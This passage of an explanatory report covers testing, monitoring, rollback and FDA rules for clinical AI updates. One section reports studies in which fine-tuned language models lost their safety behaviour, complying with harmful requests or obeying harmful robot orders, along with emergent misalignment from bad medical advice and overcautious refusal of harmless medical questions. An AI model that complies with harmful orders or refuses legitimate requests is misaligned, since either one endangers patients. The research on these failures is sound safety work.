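As before, B is the benefit, h(k, g) is the new version's rate of harm k in group g, and L(k) is the limit. All bounds are at 95% confidence, so the old version stays in place unless the data clearly support the new one.

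Suppose a triage system may miss at most 5% of emergencies, and the hospital tests the update on 1,000 emergency cases. Although 5% of those cases is 50, the hospital can accept no more than 38 misses if it wants to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%.

| True miss rate of the update | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 4% | 41% |
| 3% | 94% |

An update that misses 4% of emergencies is within the limit but would fail this test more than half the time. Adding limits makes passing harder. An update with a 94% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 54% chance of passing all ten. A hospital should therefore set limits only for harms that would lead it to reject an update, and collect enough cases to test each limit.

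The patient groups should include people who lack the data that an update adds. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department. They used records of 78,475 visits and compared this update with ordinary retraining on the old inputs. In each case, the model put the highest-scoring 20% of visits on an alert list.

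With the laboratory results, the list included more of the admitted patients overall. But it included only 4.2% of those who had not had blood tests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. Patients with results had taken their places on the list. A second hospital's records showed almost the same drop, from 22.6% to 4.9%.

Measured calibration had improved, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem. Siddappa and colleagues largely fixed it by setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results, with almost no drop in the total number caught.

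### Non-inferiority and the choice of margin

Some updates aim to improve one measure while leaving another roughly unchanged. A non-inferiority test checks that any loss is smaller than a margin m chosen in advance:

H₀: loss ≥ m, against H₁: loss < m

The MASAI mammography trial used this kind of test. For a software update, the hospital can run both versions on the same patients, which makes the comparison much more precise. Here are hypothetical results for 1,000 patients who were readmitted.

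| | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 550 | 50 |
| Old version misses | 40 | 360 |

Sensitivity falls from 60% to 59%. Only the 90 patients on whom the versions disagree affect the uncertainty, and the standard error is about √90 / 1,000, or 0.95 percentage points. The upper 95% bound on the loss is 1 + 1.645 × 0.95, or about 2.6 points. The update passes if the largest allowed loss is 3 points, but fails if it is 2.

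A small margin requires a lot of data. If the two versions are equally sensitive and disagree on 9% of readmitted patients, a hospital needs data on about 220 readmitted patients to give the update an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points. At 150 readmissions a month, that takes six weeks. With a margin of 1 point, it needs about 5,600 patients, which takes three years. Hospitals and manufacturers will therefore be tempted to choose wide margins, which allow losses to build up.

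### Gradual loss across updates

Suppose ten updates to the readmission model each lower sensitivity by one point. Each can pass a test that it is less than 3 points worse than the previous version, yet together they lower sensitivity from 60% to 50%. The model then misses 75 of the 150 patients who return each month, up from 60. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

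Comparing every update with the original would stop this decline, but it would let later updates undo earlier gains. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 70%, a later one could cut it to 58% and still pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated both problems in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their rule accepted an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. In the first scenario, each proposed update gained a little on one measure and lost twice as much on the other. In the second, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better.

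| Comparison used for approval | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, changing quality |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the previous version failed in the first scenario, and comparing it with the original did poorly in the second. Only the last rule did well in both scenarios.

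An error budget limits how many bad updates are likely to pass by chance across a series of updates. If ten harmful updates each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one got through would be 40%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the ten tests, allowing each a 0.5% chance of passing a harmful update, but each test then needs nearly twice as many patients. Feng and colleagues used a more flexible budget. Each test uses part of it, and that part becomes available again after a set period. In another version, the budget for later tests also grows when a test shows that an update is clearly better.

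This caution delays good updates, so some patients have to wait for a better model. When every proposed update raised sensitivity by about 4 points, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75.3% under the budget rule, 77.1% when updates only had to match the last version, and 79.0% when every update was accepted.

The guarantee also assumes that a version that is better today will still be better later. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, the budget rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have had 77.3%. Drift can cause such changes in ranking in a hospital. The researchers suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with the automatic rule used in between.

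### Reusing the test data

Labelled medical cases are expensive, so developers like to test each update on the same set. But they learn something about those particular cases from every result. A developer who keeps whichever updates score well will eventually fit the model to the quirks of the test set, even without meaning to.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which the first model was already the best possible, so no change could improve it. A developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases, and each test had a 10% chance of passing a change that was no better. In 75% of simulations, at least one inferior version won approval. The tests suggested that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

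To address this, the researchers first limit feedback to whether each update passed. The developer can still react to those results, so over 15 updates there are 32,767 possible combinations of earlier results and next test. Dividing the error budget equally among them is safe but very strict. The researchers therefore pass unused budget on to later tests after an approval. They also allow for the similarity between successive models, and one version requires the developer to state an updating plan in advance.

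In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly helpful updates, equal division approved two updates on average and reached a final AUC of 0.75. The version with a stated plan approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive care records, where the model predicted low blood pressure half an hour ahead, but the differences were smaller. No method of this kind keeps an old test set relevant, so a hospital also needs to add recent cases as patients and treatments change.

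Even a single update can mislead a developer if it is the best of many candidates. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls an update a false improvement if it looks better on the data used to choose it but is no better on new data. Across five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with apparent gains of half a point or less were false improvements. For gains above two points, the share was 0% to 4%.

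The proposed gate divides the labelled cases into three parts, selects an update using two and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if the lower bound on the gain exceeds a minimum. On 12 clinical tasks using past data, false improvements fell from 20% of accepted updates to none. Those tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction was not statistically clear when the analysis treated each source as one unit. The gate evaluated the clinical updates by net benefit, which can rise even when an update breaks a safety limit, so the gate can replace only the first line of the acceptance rule.

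### Patients whose predictions change

In the table of 1,000 readmitted patients, sensitivity fell by only one point, but the new version missed 50 patients the old one had flagged. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the term "predictive churn" for changes in individual predictions after an update. Some churn is necessary, because an update cannot correct errors without changing some predictions. But a family may reasonably ask why a child who was at high risk last week is at low risk today when nothing about the child has changed.

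Part of the cause is chance. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrained several kinds of model 100 times, in some cases changing only the random numbers used in training, and found that models with similar accuracy could give the same patient different risk estimates.

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied this in 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. The team divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared ways of retraining the models from one period to the next. The ranges below cover four analyses, by sex, age, parents' education and income. "Arbitrariness" reflects how much a prediction depends on which patients happened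 to be in the training sample, so lower is better.

| Retraining method | Average AUC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Latest period only | 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data | 0.64 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64 to 0.65 | 0.07 to 0.08 |

From 0% to 7% of predictions flipped between one retraining and the next. If 5% flipped in the readmission example, 50 of 1,000 patients would get a different result. If 25 of them gained a flag and 25 lost one, the total flagged would still be 260, so a chart of that total would not show the changes.

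Frequent flips were somewhat more common in some groups, affecting 5.4% of patients from lower-income homes and 3.6% of those from higher-income homes. These gaps are small and the models were weak, so the study is better evidence that hospitals should measure flips than of how often flips occur elsewhere. Its figures for a second measure of instability are hard to use because the text gives an average of 31.9% of patients, while the table shows 9% to 17% in each group.

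Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions in this study, while retraining on only the latest period was barely better than not updating the model. But if the old data contain labels that the model has distorted, retraining on all of it preserves those errors.

A hospital can also measure how often an update keeps the old model's correct rankings. Siddappa and colleagues use a measure called rank-based compatibility:

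C = P(new version ranks the pair correctly | old version ranked it correctly)

One score for an update is the share of patient pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the update also ranks correctly. Each pair contains one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. An update that copied the old model would score 1 without fixing anything, so a second score measures the share of wrongly ranked pairs that the update corrects. Clinicians should review a sample of the patients whom the old model correctly flagged and the update does not, since the update may harm them.

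### Why language models can lose safe behaviour

Late in training, developers usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests. Further training on a new task changes many of the same parameters. If the new examples contain no dangerous requests, nothing in the training penalises the model for forgetting how to handle them. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

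Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained a small open model, LLaMA2-7B, to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on 5,000 harmless school mathematics problems. Afterwards it complied with 66% of harmful test requests. The rate was 46% when the second round of training used harmless programming examples instead, and 6% when it used film reviews, so the damage depends heavily on the new task.

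Medical training does not always have this effect. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with the general models they were adapted from. The medical versions broke medical ethics rules 3.4 percentage points less often on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

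That average combines changes in both directions. Seven of the 14 medical models were safer than their general counterparts. The smaller version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than the model it came from, while the larger one was safer. A hospital therefore cannot assume that medical training has preserved a particular model's safety. The test measured whether models obeyed harmful orders, so it does not show whether medical training makes dangerous mistakes more common.

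Tests after medical training should cover more than medicine, because wrong medical examples can also make a model's answers on other subjects harmful. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. The bad advice was deliberate and made up the whole training set, so the experiment does not show that a few mistaken edits by clinicians would have the same effect.

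### Protecting safe behaviour during training

Alssum and colleagues compared several protections. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after training on mathematics or programming, and its score on the mathematics task.

| Protection | How it works | Harmful compliance: mathematics | Harmful compliance: programming | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
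| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to parameters that matter for safety | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps internal responses to the new examples close to the old model's | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | Blocks changes that would increase errors on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Dark experience replay | Repeats stored safety examples during training | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

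Replay works by adding a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

error on the new task + λ × (new output − old output)² on stored safety examples

The "old output" comes from the safe model before the new training, and λ sets how strongly training protects it. A-GEM instead limits safety loss. At each step, the software calculates the direction that would reduce errors on the new task. If moving that way would increase errors on the stored examples, it removes the conflicting part of the step.

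Limiting how much the parameters could change was the weakest of these protections. It left the model unsafe after mathematics training and cut the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Parameters are only an indirect guide to behaviour, whereas replay checks the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

The team then replaced 10% of the training examples with harmful ones. After mathematics training, compliance stayed at 2.3% with replay but rose to 16.6% with A-GEM. With 20% harmful examples, learning without forgetting failed almost completely, with compliance at 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay. Replay needed only 250 stored examples for 5,000 new ones.

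Replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With 10% harmful examples in the mathematics data, it refused 14.4% of these requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. In a hospital, a question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller might sound dangerous, and refusing to answer could harm the patient. The stored examples should therefore include safe answers to legitimate medical questions that sound alarming.

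Developers can use data selection to remove risky examples, such as unsupported edits and known bad advice, before training. But harmless-looking examples can also weaken safety, as the mathematics results show. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work on identifying such examples but did not test data selection.

None of these experiments used medical training data, and the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. The medical study by Nakao and Takemoto tested a different protection, a written reminder to behave responsibly. The reminder lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made the smaller MedGemma model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%. Replay is the most promising of these methods for medical models, but a developer would have to retest both safety and refusals after using it.

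### A worked release procedure

Suppose the triage system advises 10,000 patients a month, 500 of whom have an emergency, and its supplier offers an update. The hospital could release the update in four steps.

1. **Frozen safety tests.** Run the update on 1,000 emergency cases that the supplier has never seen, 200 of them involving an interpreter. Accept at most 38 misses overall and 4 among the interpreter cases. Add tests for needless emergency referrals and refusals, and compare the results with every approved version.
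2. **Shadow deployment.** Run the update silently on live conversations to find technical faults and count changed recommendations.
3. **Limited rollout.** Give the update to a random 10% of patients for two months, then to half, then to everyone.
4. **Rollback.** Keep the old version ready throughout, and return to it if the stopping rule is met.

The hospital writes the stopping rule before the rollout. One option is the betting method described earlier, set up to detect a miss rate of 15% when the limit is 5%. Each missed emergency multiplies the stake by 0.15 / 0.05, or 3, and each emergency handled correctly multiplies it by 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.895. The rollout stops if the stake reaches 20. Staff can use a table instead of doing the calculation.

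| Missed emergencies so far | Stop if they occurred within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 emergencies |
| 4 | 16 emergencies |
| 5 | 27 emergencies |
| 6 | 38 emergencies |
| 7 | 49 emergencies |

If the true miss rate is 5% or lower, the rule has at most a 5% chance of ever stopping the rollout by mistake. If the true miss rate is 15%, the rule stops the rollout after about 45 emergencies on average. Staff should also pause the rollout the same day if the update may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

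The main benefit of a limited rollout is that the update handles fewer emergencies while staff wait to learn the outcomes. It does not reduce the number of emergencies needed to detect a problem. Suppose the outcomes take 15 days to learn and the update misses 15% of emergencies. With a full release, another 250 emergencies would arrive during the delay, and the update would miss about 44 in total before anyone stopped it. With a 10% rollout, only 25 more would arrive, and the total missed would be about 10.

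Completing the first stage of the rollout without a stop is weak evidence that the update is safe, because the update will have handled only about 100 emergencies by then. Most of the evidence about the miss rate comes from the frozen tests, and the rollout mainly guards against failures those tests were not designed to detect.

For rollback to work, the hospital has to save the old model together with its instructions, thresholds and search sources, and check regularly that it still runs on current data. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract has to require the supplier to keep the old version available. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o, which would be a long time for an emergency triage system, so a hospital should practise the switch and have a manual procedure to use until it is complete. Rollback protects only future patients, so staff also need a list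 of every patient the faulty version was used for, so that they can contact those who may still be in danger.

### When the old version is the greater risk

All these safeguards favour the version already in use, which is sensible while that version meets its safety limits but can be dangerous when it does not. Suppose drift has raised the current system's miss rate to 8%, or 40 emergencies a month, and early tests suggest that the update would miss 4%, or 20. If that estimate is right, each extra month of testing leads to 20 avoidable misses. If the update actually misses 12%, releasing it adds 20 misses a month. Because the potential harms are equal, releasing the update is better than testing it further once it is more likely than not to be safer, well before the hospital reaches 95% confidence.

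The hospital usually has other choices, such as sending doubtful cases to a nurse, switching the system off, or starting a limited rollout earlier with closer supervision. It should write these emergency rules in advance too, because otherwise a supplier could call any update urgent.

An update smaller than full retraining is often enough. In their review of quality improvement for clinical AI, Feng and colleagues distinguish full retraining from recalibration, which converts the old scores to new ones, and revision, which adds a few variables. Hospitals collect data slowly, and simple updates can work very well with few cases, while complex ones are more likely to fit noise. If the only change is that readmissions have become rarer, recalibration can correct the predicted risks without changing the order in which the model ranks patients, though the hospital would still need to check the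 threshold.

Hospitals must also decide whether to update a model on a schedule or only after monitoring finds a problem. Feng and colleagues note that regular updates can improve a model and help it adapt faster to change, but that many continual updating methods come with weak guarantees or none. Even a guarantee of better average performance over several years would allow a bad month or a decline in one patient group. For most hospitals, the safer course is to monitor continuously but update only when there is a fault to fix or a benefit large enough to test.

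## Who watches, who decides and who can switch the system off

An alarm protects patients only if somebody acts on it. In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a system offline before they buy it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three powers: to override the system immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to return it to use.

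### From an alarm to a repaired system

A hospital can assign these decisions in advance. Here is a possible plan for the triage system in the previous section, with illustrative deadlines.

| Step | Who | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Named owner, with a deputy for nights and holidays | Logs the alarm and tells the senior clinician on duty | One hour |
| Override | Any clinician using the system | Sets aside its advice for one patient and records why | At once |
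| Suspension | Senior clinician on duty | Switches the system off and starts the manual procedure | Same day |
| Investigation | Quality team and supplier | Looks for the cause | One week |
| Repair | Supplier or hospital IT staff | Fixes a data feed, restores the old version or changes a threshold | Depends on the cause |
| Return to use | A clinical safety lead who did not make the repair | Checks the frozen safety tests and approves a limited restart | After the tests |

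The investigators should start with causes they can check quickly, such as a new software version or a changed laboratory code like the one at Mayo Clinic. A change in patients or treatment takes longer to confirm.

Whether to suspend the system before investigating depends on what replaces it. Suppose a faulty triage system misses 20 more emergencies a month than the manual procedure, while a working one misses 5 fewer. Switching it off is the better choice if the chance of a fault, p, satisfies

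20p > 5(1 − p)

which means any p above 20%. If one alarm in three has turned out to be real, the hospital should switch the system off first. By the same arithmetic, it should keep the system off until the chance that the fault remains is below 20%. A hospital with a poor manual procedure would have to tolerate a higher risk of a fault, so improving that procedure also makes it easier to suspend the system.

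### Hospital, manufacturer or outside registry

Three kinds of organisation could do the monitoring. A registry here means an outside body that collects results from many hospitals.

| | Hospital | Manufacturer | Outside registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Full records, including what staff did, but only for its own patients | Software logs and complaints from many customers, but often no patient outcomes | Whatever the participating hospitals send |
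| Incentive | Its own patients are at risk, but it may not want to publicise its errors | It can repair the fault, but reporting one may cost it sales | It has no product to defend, but depends on its funder and on volunteers |
| Cost | Every hospital repeats the work | One system can serve all customers, who pay for it in the price | Hospitals share the analysis, but each must prepare its data |

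In their 2022 review of quality improvement for clinical AI, Feng, Phillips and colleagues proposed that hospitals create AI quality units. These would bring together clinicians, statisticians and IT staff, much as existing quality teams do for infections or surgery. A hospital unit can find out whether and why a nurse called a patient, but a manufacturer usually can't.

But rare harms take a lot of time and work for one hospital to study. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. If a hospital sees 50 emergencies a month and each review takes ten minutes, the study takes five years and 500 hours of work. Twenty such hospitals could do it together in three months, with 25 hours of work each. But pooling hospitals can hide a local fault, just as pooling tasks can, so a registry also has to check each hospital's results separately.

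Public documents rarely show that manufacturers have planned this work. The review mentioned earlier found plans for surveillance after deployment for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools, but it relied on the summaries the FDA publishes. Some manufacturers may have plans that those summaries omit, so the 9% figure is better evidence of poor disclosure than of how many tools go unmonitored.

In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements. The companies argued that their existing quality-system duties were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled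 Medical Devices* (2025) asked for monitoring standards for vendors and for help with incentives and infrastructure. Each group preferred that others do more of the work. The American College of Radiology (ACR) was a partial exception, since it stressed that hospitals should test products locally before accepting them.

American hospitals must already report a death that a medical device may have caused to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. This works for a broken pump, but when a risk score fails to flag a patient who then deteriorates, the case looks like any other deterioration, so staff may never suspect the software.

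ECRI is trying to fill this gap by opening its problem-reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI, and by surveying 124 quality, safety, risk and compliance leaders. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that nearly a third of those leaders had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached or affected a patient. These figures are recollections from a small group, with no count of how often the tools were right.

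ECRI's second effort is an FDA contract to track AI devices in hospitals. Schabacker announced it on 18 November 2026 without giving a timetable or contract value, and ECRI (2026) announced it formally on 3 December. Participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group, and ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from use and publish the results on public dashboards. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, says that recruitment runs until March 2027 and describes the project as infrastructure building, not enforcement. ECRI will also test some devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*.

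The combination is promising because a laboratory can test every product on the same cases, while hospital data show what happens to patients. But hospitals that volunteer probably monitor their AI better than most, and the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. The dashboards may therefore provide little information about a rarely used product in a small hospital. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that no standardised tools or datasets exist for monitoring AI after deployment, so ECRI will have to choose many of the measures itself.

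### A clinician in the loop

Suppliers often answer safety concerns by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. That is enough only if clinicians notice when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when it is mistaken, makes them less likely to notice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

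| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group failed to correct more than half of the bad suggestions. That group had only five people, and the experiment didn't affect anyone's care. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long list of cases.

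Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, which might for instance always diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

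The researchers also showed some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. These explanations should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant areas. But biased advice still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Without explanations, unbiased advice raised accuracy by 2.9 points, so on these figures advice would do more harm than good if more than about one case in five received the biased version (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)).

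Training does not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received sound advice from a language model on six written cases, and the other received advice with planted errors in three of them. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The trial was small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

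None of this shows that clinicians are useless as a check. Radiologists working with AI did well in the MASAI mammography trial, and clinical officers in Kenya erred in the opposite direction by ignoring much sound advice. But the share of errors that clinicians catch can change without anyone noticing. Suppose 5% of a model's draft letters contain errors and clinicians catch 60% of them, so 2% of letters go out with an error. An update halves the model's error rate to 2.5%, but clinicians come to trust it and catch only 20% of the errors, so 2% of letters still go out with one.

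Schabacker made a similar point about X-rays, that a hospital can require a doctor to look at the image without knowing how often the doctor catches a consequential error. The hospital can find out by planting errors in a few outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes the rest before they reach a patient. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the hospital would know their catch rate to within about 9 percentage points. It could also have some clinicians record their judgement before they see the output, which takes longer but gives them an independent opinion to compare with the AI's.

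### Loss of skill

A second, slower problem is that clinicians who rely on a system may get worse at working without it, which they have to do whenever the hospital switches it off.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to help spot such growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one precancerous growth.

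| Examinations | Patients with an adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, the fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

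Some researchers doubted that AI was the cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so doctors might have found less because they were tired. The last row of the table supports an explanation of this kind. If AI helps doctors find growths and nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been higher than 28.4%, but it was lower, so patients or working conditions may also have changed. The study was observational and covered three months of exposure, so it raises a real concern but does not show how large the loss is or whether it lasts.

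As a cheap precaution, a hospital can still schedule regular sessions without AI and chart the results. These sessions would keep staff in practice, show whether their unaided performance is falling, and provide the comparison group needed for monitoring. If a good trial has shown that the system saves lives, the hospital should use simulated cases instead.

### American rules on updates

In December 2022, Congress gave PCCPs, the update plans from the previous section, a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The first plans had emerged as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In its guidance on PCCPs for AI, first finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan to have three parts.

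| Part of the plan | Question it answers | Example for a mammography classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What may change? | Retraining on images from newer machines |
| Modification protocol | How will the manufacturer build, test and release it? | Which images it will use, and the sensitivity and specificity the new version must reach |
| Impact assessment | What could go wrong, and what limits the risk? | Lower accuracy on older machines, with separate tests for them |

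A manufacturer can release an update without a new application if the update stays within the authorised plan and passes its tests. An update outside the plan may need a new application. The statute also lets the FDA require manufacturers to notify the agency or others when a device does not work as intended under the plan.

Section 515C helps prevent gradual decline. A competitor seeking clearance by comparison with an existing device must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one changed under a PCCP. But the statute sets no statistical rule for successive updates of the same device, so the protocol has to prevent the decline described in the previous section. The manufacturer also runs the tests, and hospitals may never see the results.

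Many systems fall outside these rules. American law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including certain administrative tools and some decision support that clinicians can check. Hospitals also build models for their own use, and for now the hospital may be the only body monitoring such a model. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI built and used in academic medical centres, so that it is regulated but not under the rules for commercial devices.

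### The FDA's proposed exchange

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October on risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The paper has no legal force. The FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

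Generative AI medical devices had little regulatory precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found none that the FDA appeared to have authorised. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) identifies one, UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

The most important question in the paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if the manufacturer does more monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, quotes that passage and describes several monitoring methods the FDA is considering.

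| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-benchmarking (repeating the tests used before release) | A change in the model or its instructions | New kinds of patients or questions |
| Clinicians' review of a sample of real outputs | Errors in everyday use | Rare harms, unless the sample is large |
| Drift monitoring | Changes in inputs or performance over time | Errors that leave the monitored data unchanged |
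| Supervisory agents (AI programs that check other AI) | Suspicious outputs among far more cases than people could read | Errors that the supervisor shares |

According to the paper, anyone who grades a device's answers in testing should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the device's model, even when the grader is a language model. Supervisory agents should meet the same standard, and clinicians should spot-check them in the same way as other LLM judges.

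Some devices are built on another company's language model, which that company may update. The device maker remains responsible for the finished product. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help the maker detect such changes and respond. It also suggests a voluntary confidential file in which model developers would describe their models and commit to announcing updates, though it recognises that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A PCCP helps less here, because a manufacturer can hardly specify in advance a change that another company has not told it about. A contract that keeps the old version available until the device passes its tests with the new one would protect patients better.

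Supporters of the exchange argue that it would bring faster access and better evidence. Innolitics says that a study done months before launch measures one version of a product on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product and its patients change. The evidence the FDA would give up is often limited anyway. In the device review described earlier, Abulibdeh and colleagues found posted trial results for only 12 of the 1,357 devices.

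The objection is that patients bear the risk if the monitoring turns out to be weak. For example, suppose 10,000 patients a month would use an advice system, and 2 in 1,000 of them now suffer a serious delay in care. There is an 80% chance that the system halves that rate, sparing 10 patients a month, and a 20% chance that it doubles the rate, harming 20 more a month. A one-year trial would show which is true.

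Releasing the system immediately would spare an expected 96 patients during that year (0.8 × 10 × 12). It would also harm an expected 4 patients for every month that a bad system stayed in use (0.2 × 20). Immediate release is therefore worthwhile if monitoring would catch a bad system within 24 months.

| Monitoring | Time for a CUSUM with a limit of 4 to detect the doubling | Expected number harmed |
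|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for every patient | About two weeks, plus the wait for outcomes | A few |
| Review of a random 1% of patients | More than four years | About 200 |

In this example, early release is clearly better with full follow-up and clearly worse with a small review sample. The result also depends on the 80% figure, which nobody would know for a new product. Adding up harms also leaves out fairness, since patients in a trial agree to take part, while early users of a released product may not know how little evidence there is.

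It is also unclear whether the FDA could enforce the monitoring. It can already order surveillance studies for some higher-risk devices, but Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the new ideas may need further legal powers. She also writes that the agency has offered a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to adopt it. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates. This would create a conflict of interest, because a company would gain early sales by promising to look for evidence that could end those sales. The FDA could reduce this conflict by giving each early authorisation an expiry date and renewing it only when the promised data arrive.

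### The comments on the paper

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be, but wants objective criteria with worked examples, and controls that increase gradually with risk. It also asks the FDA to count triage errors that send people to hospital needlessly as well as those that miss people who need to go, since both can cause harm.

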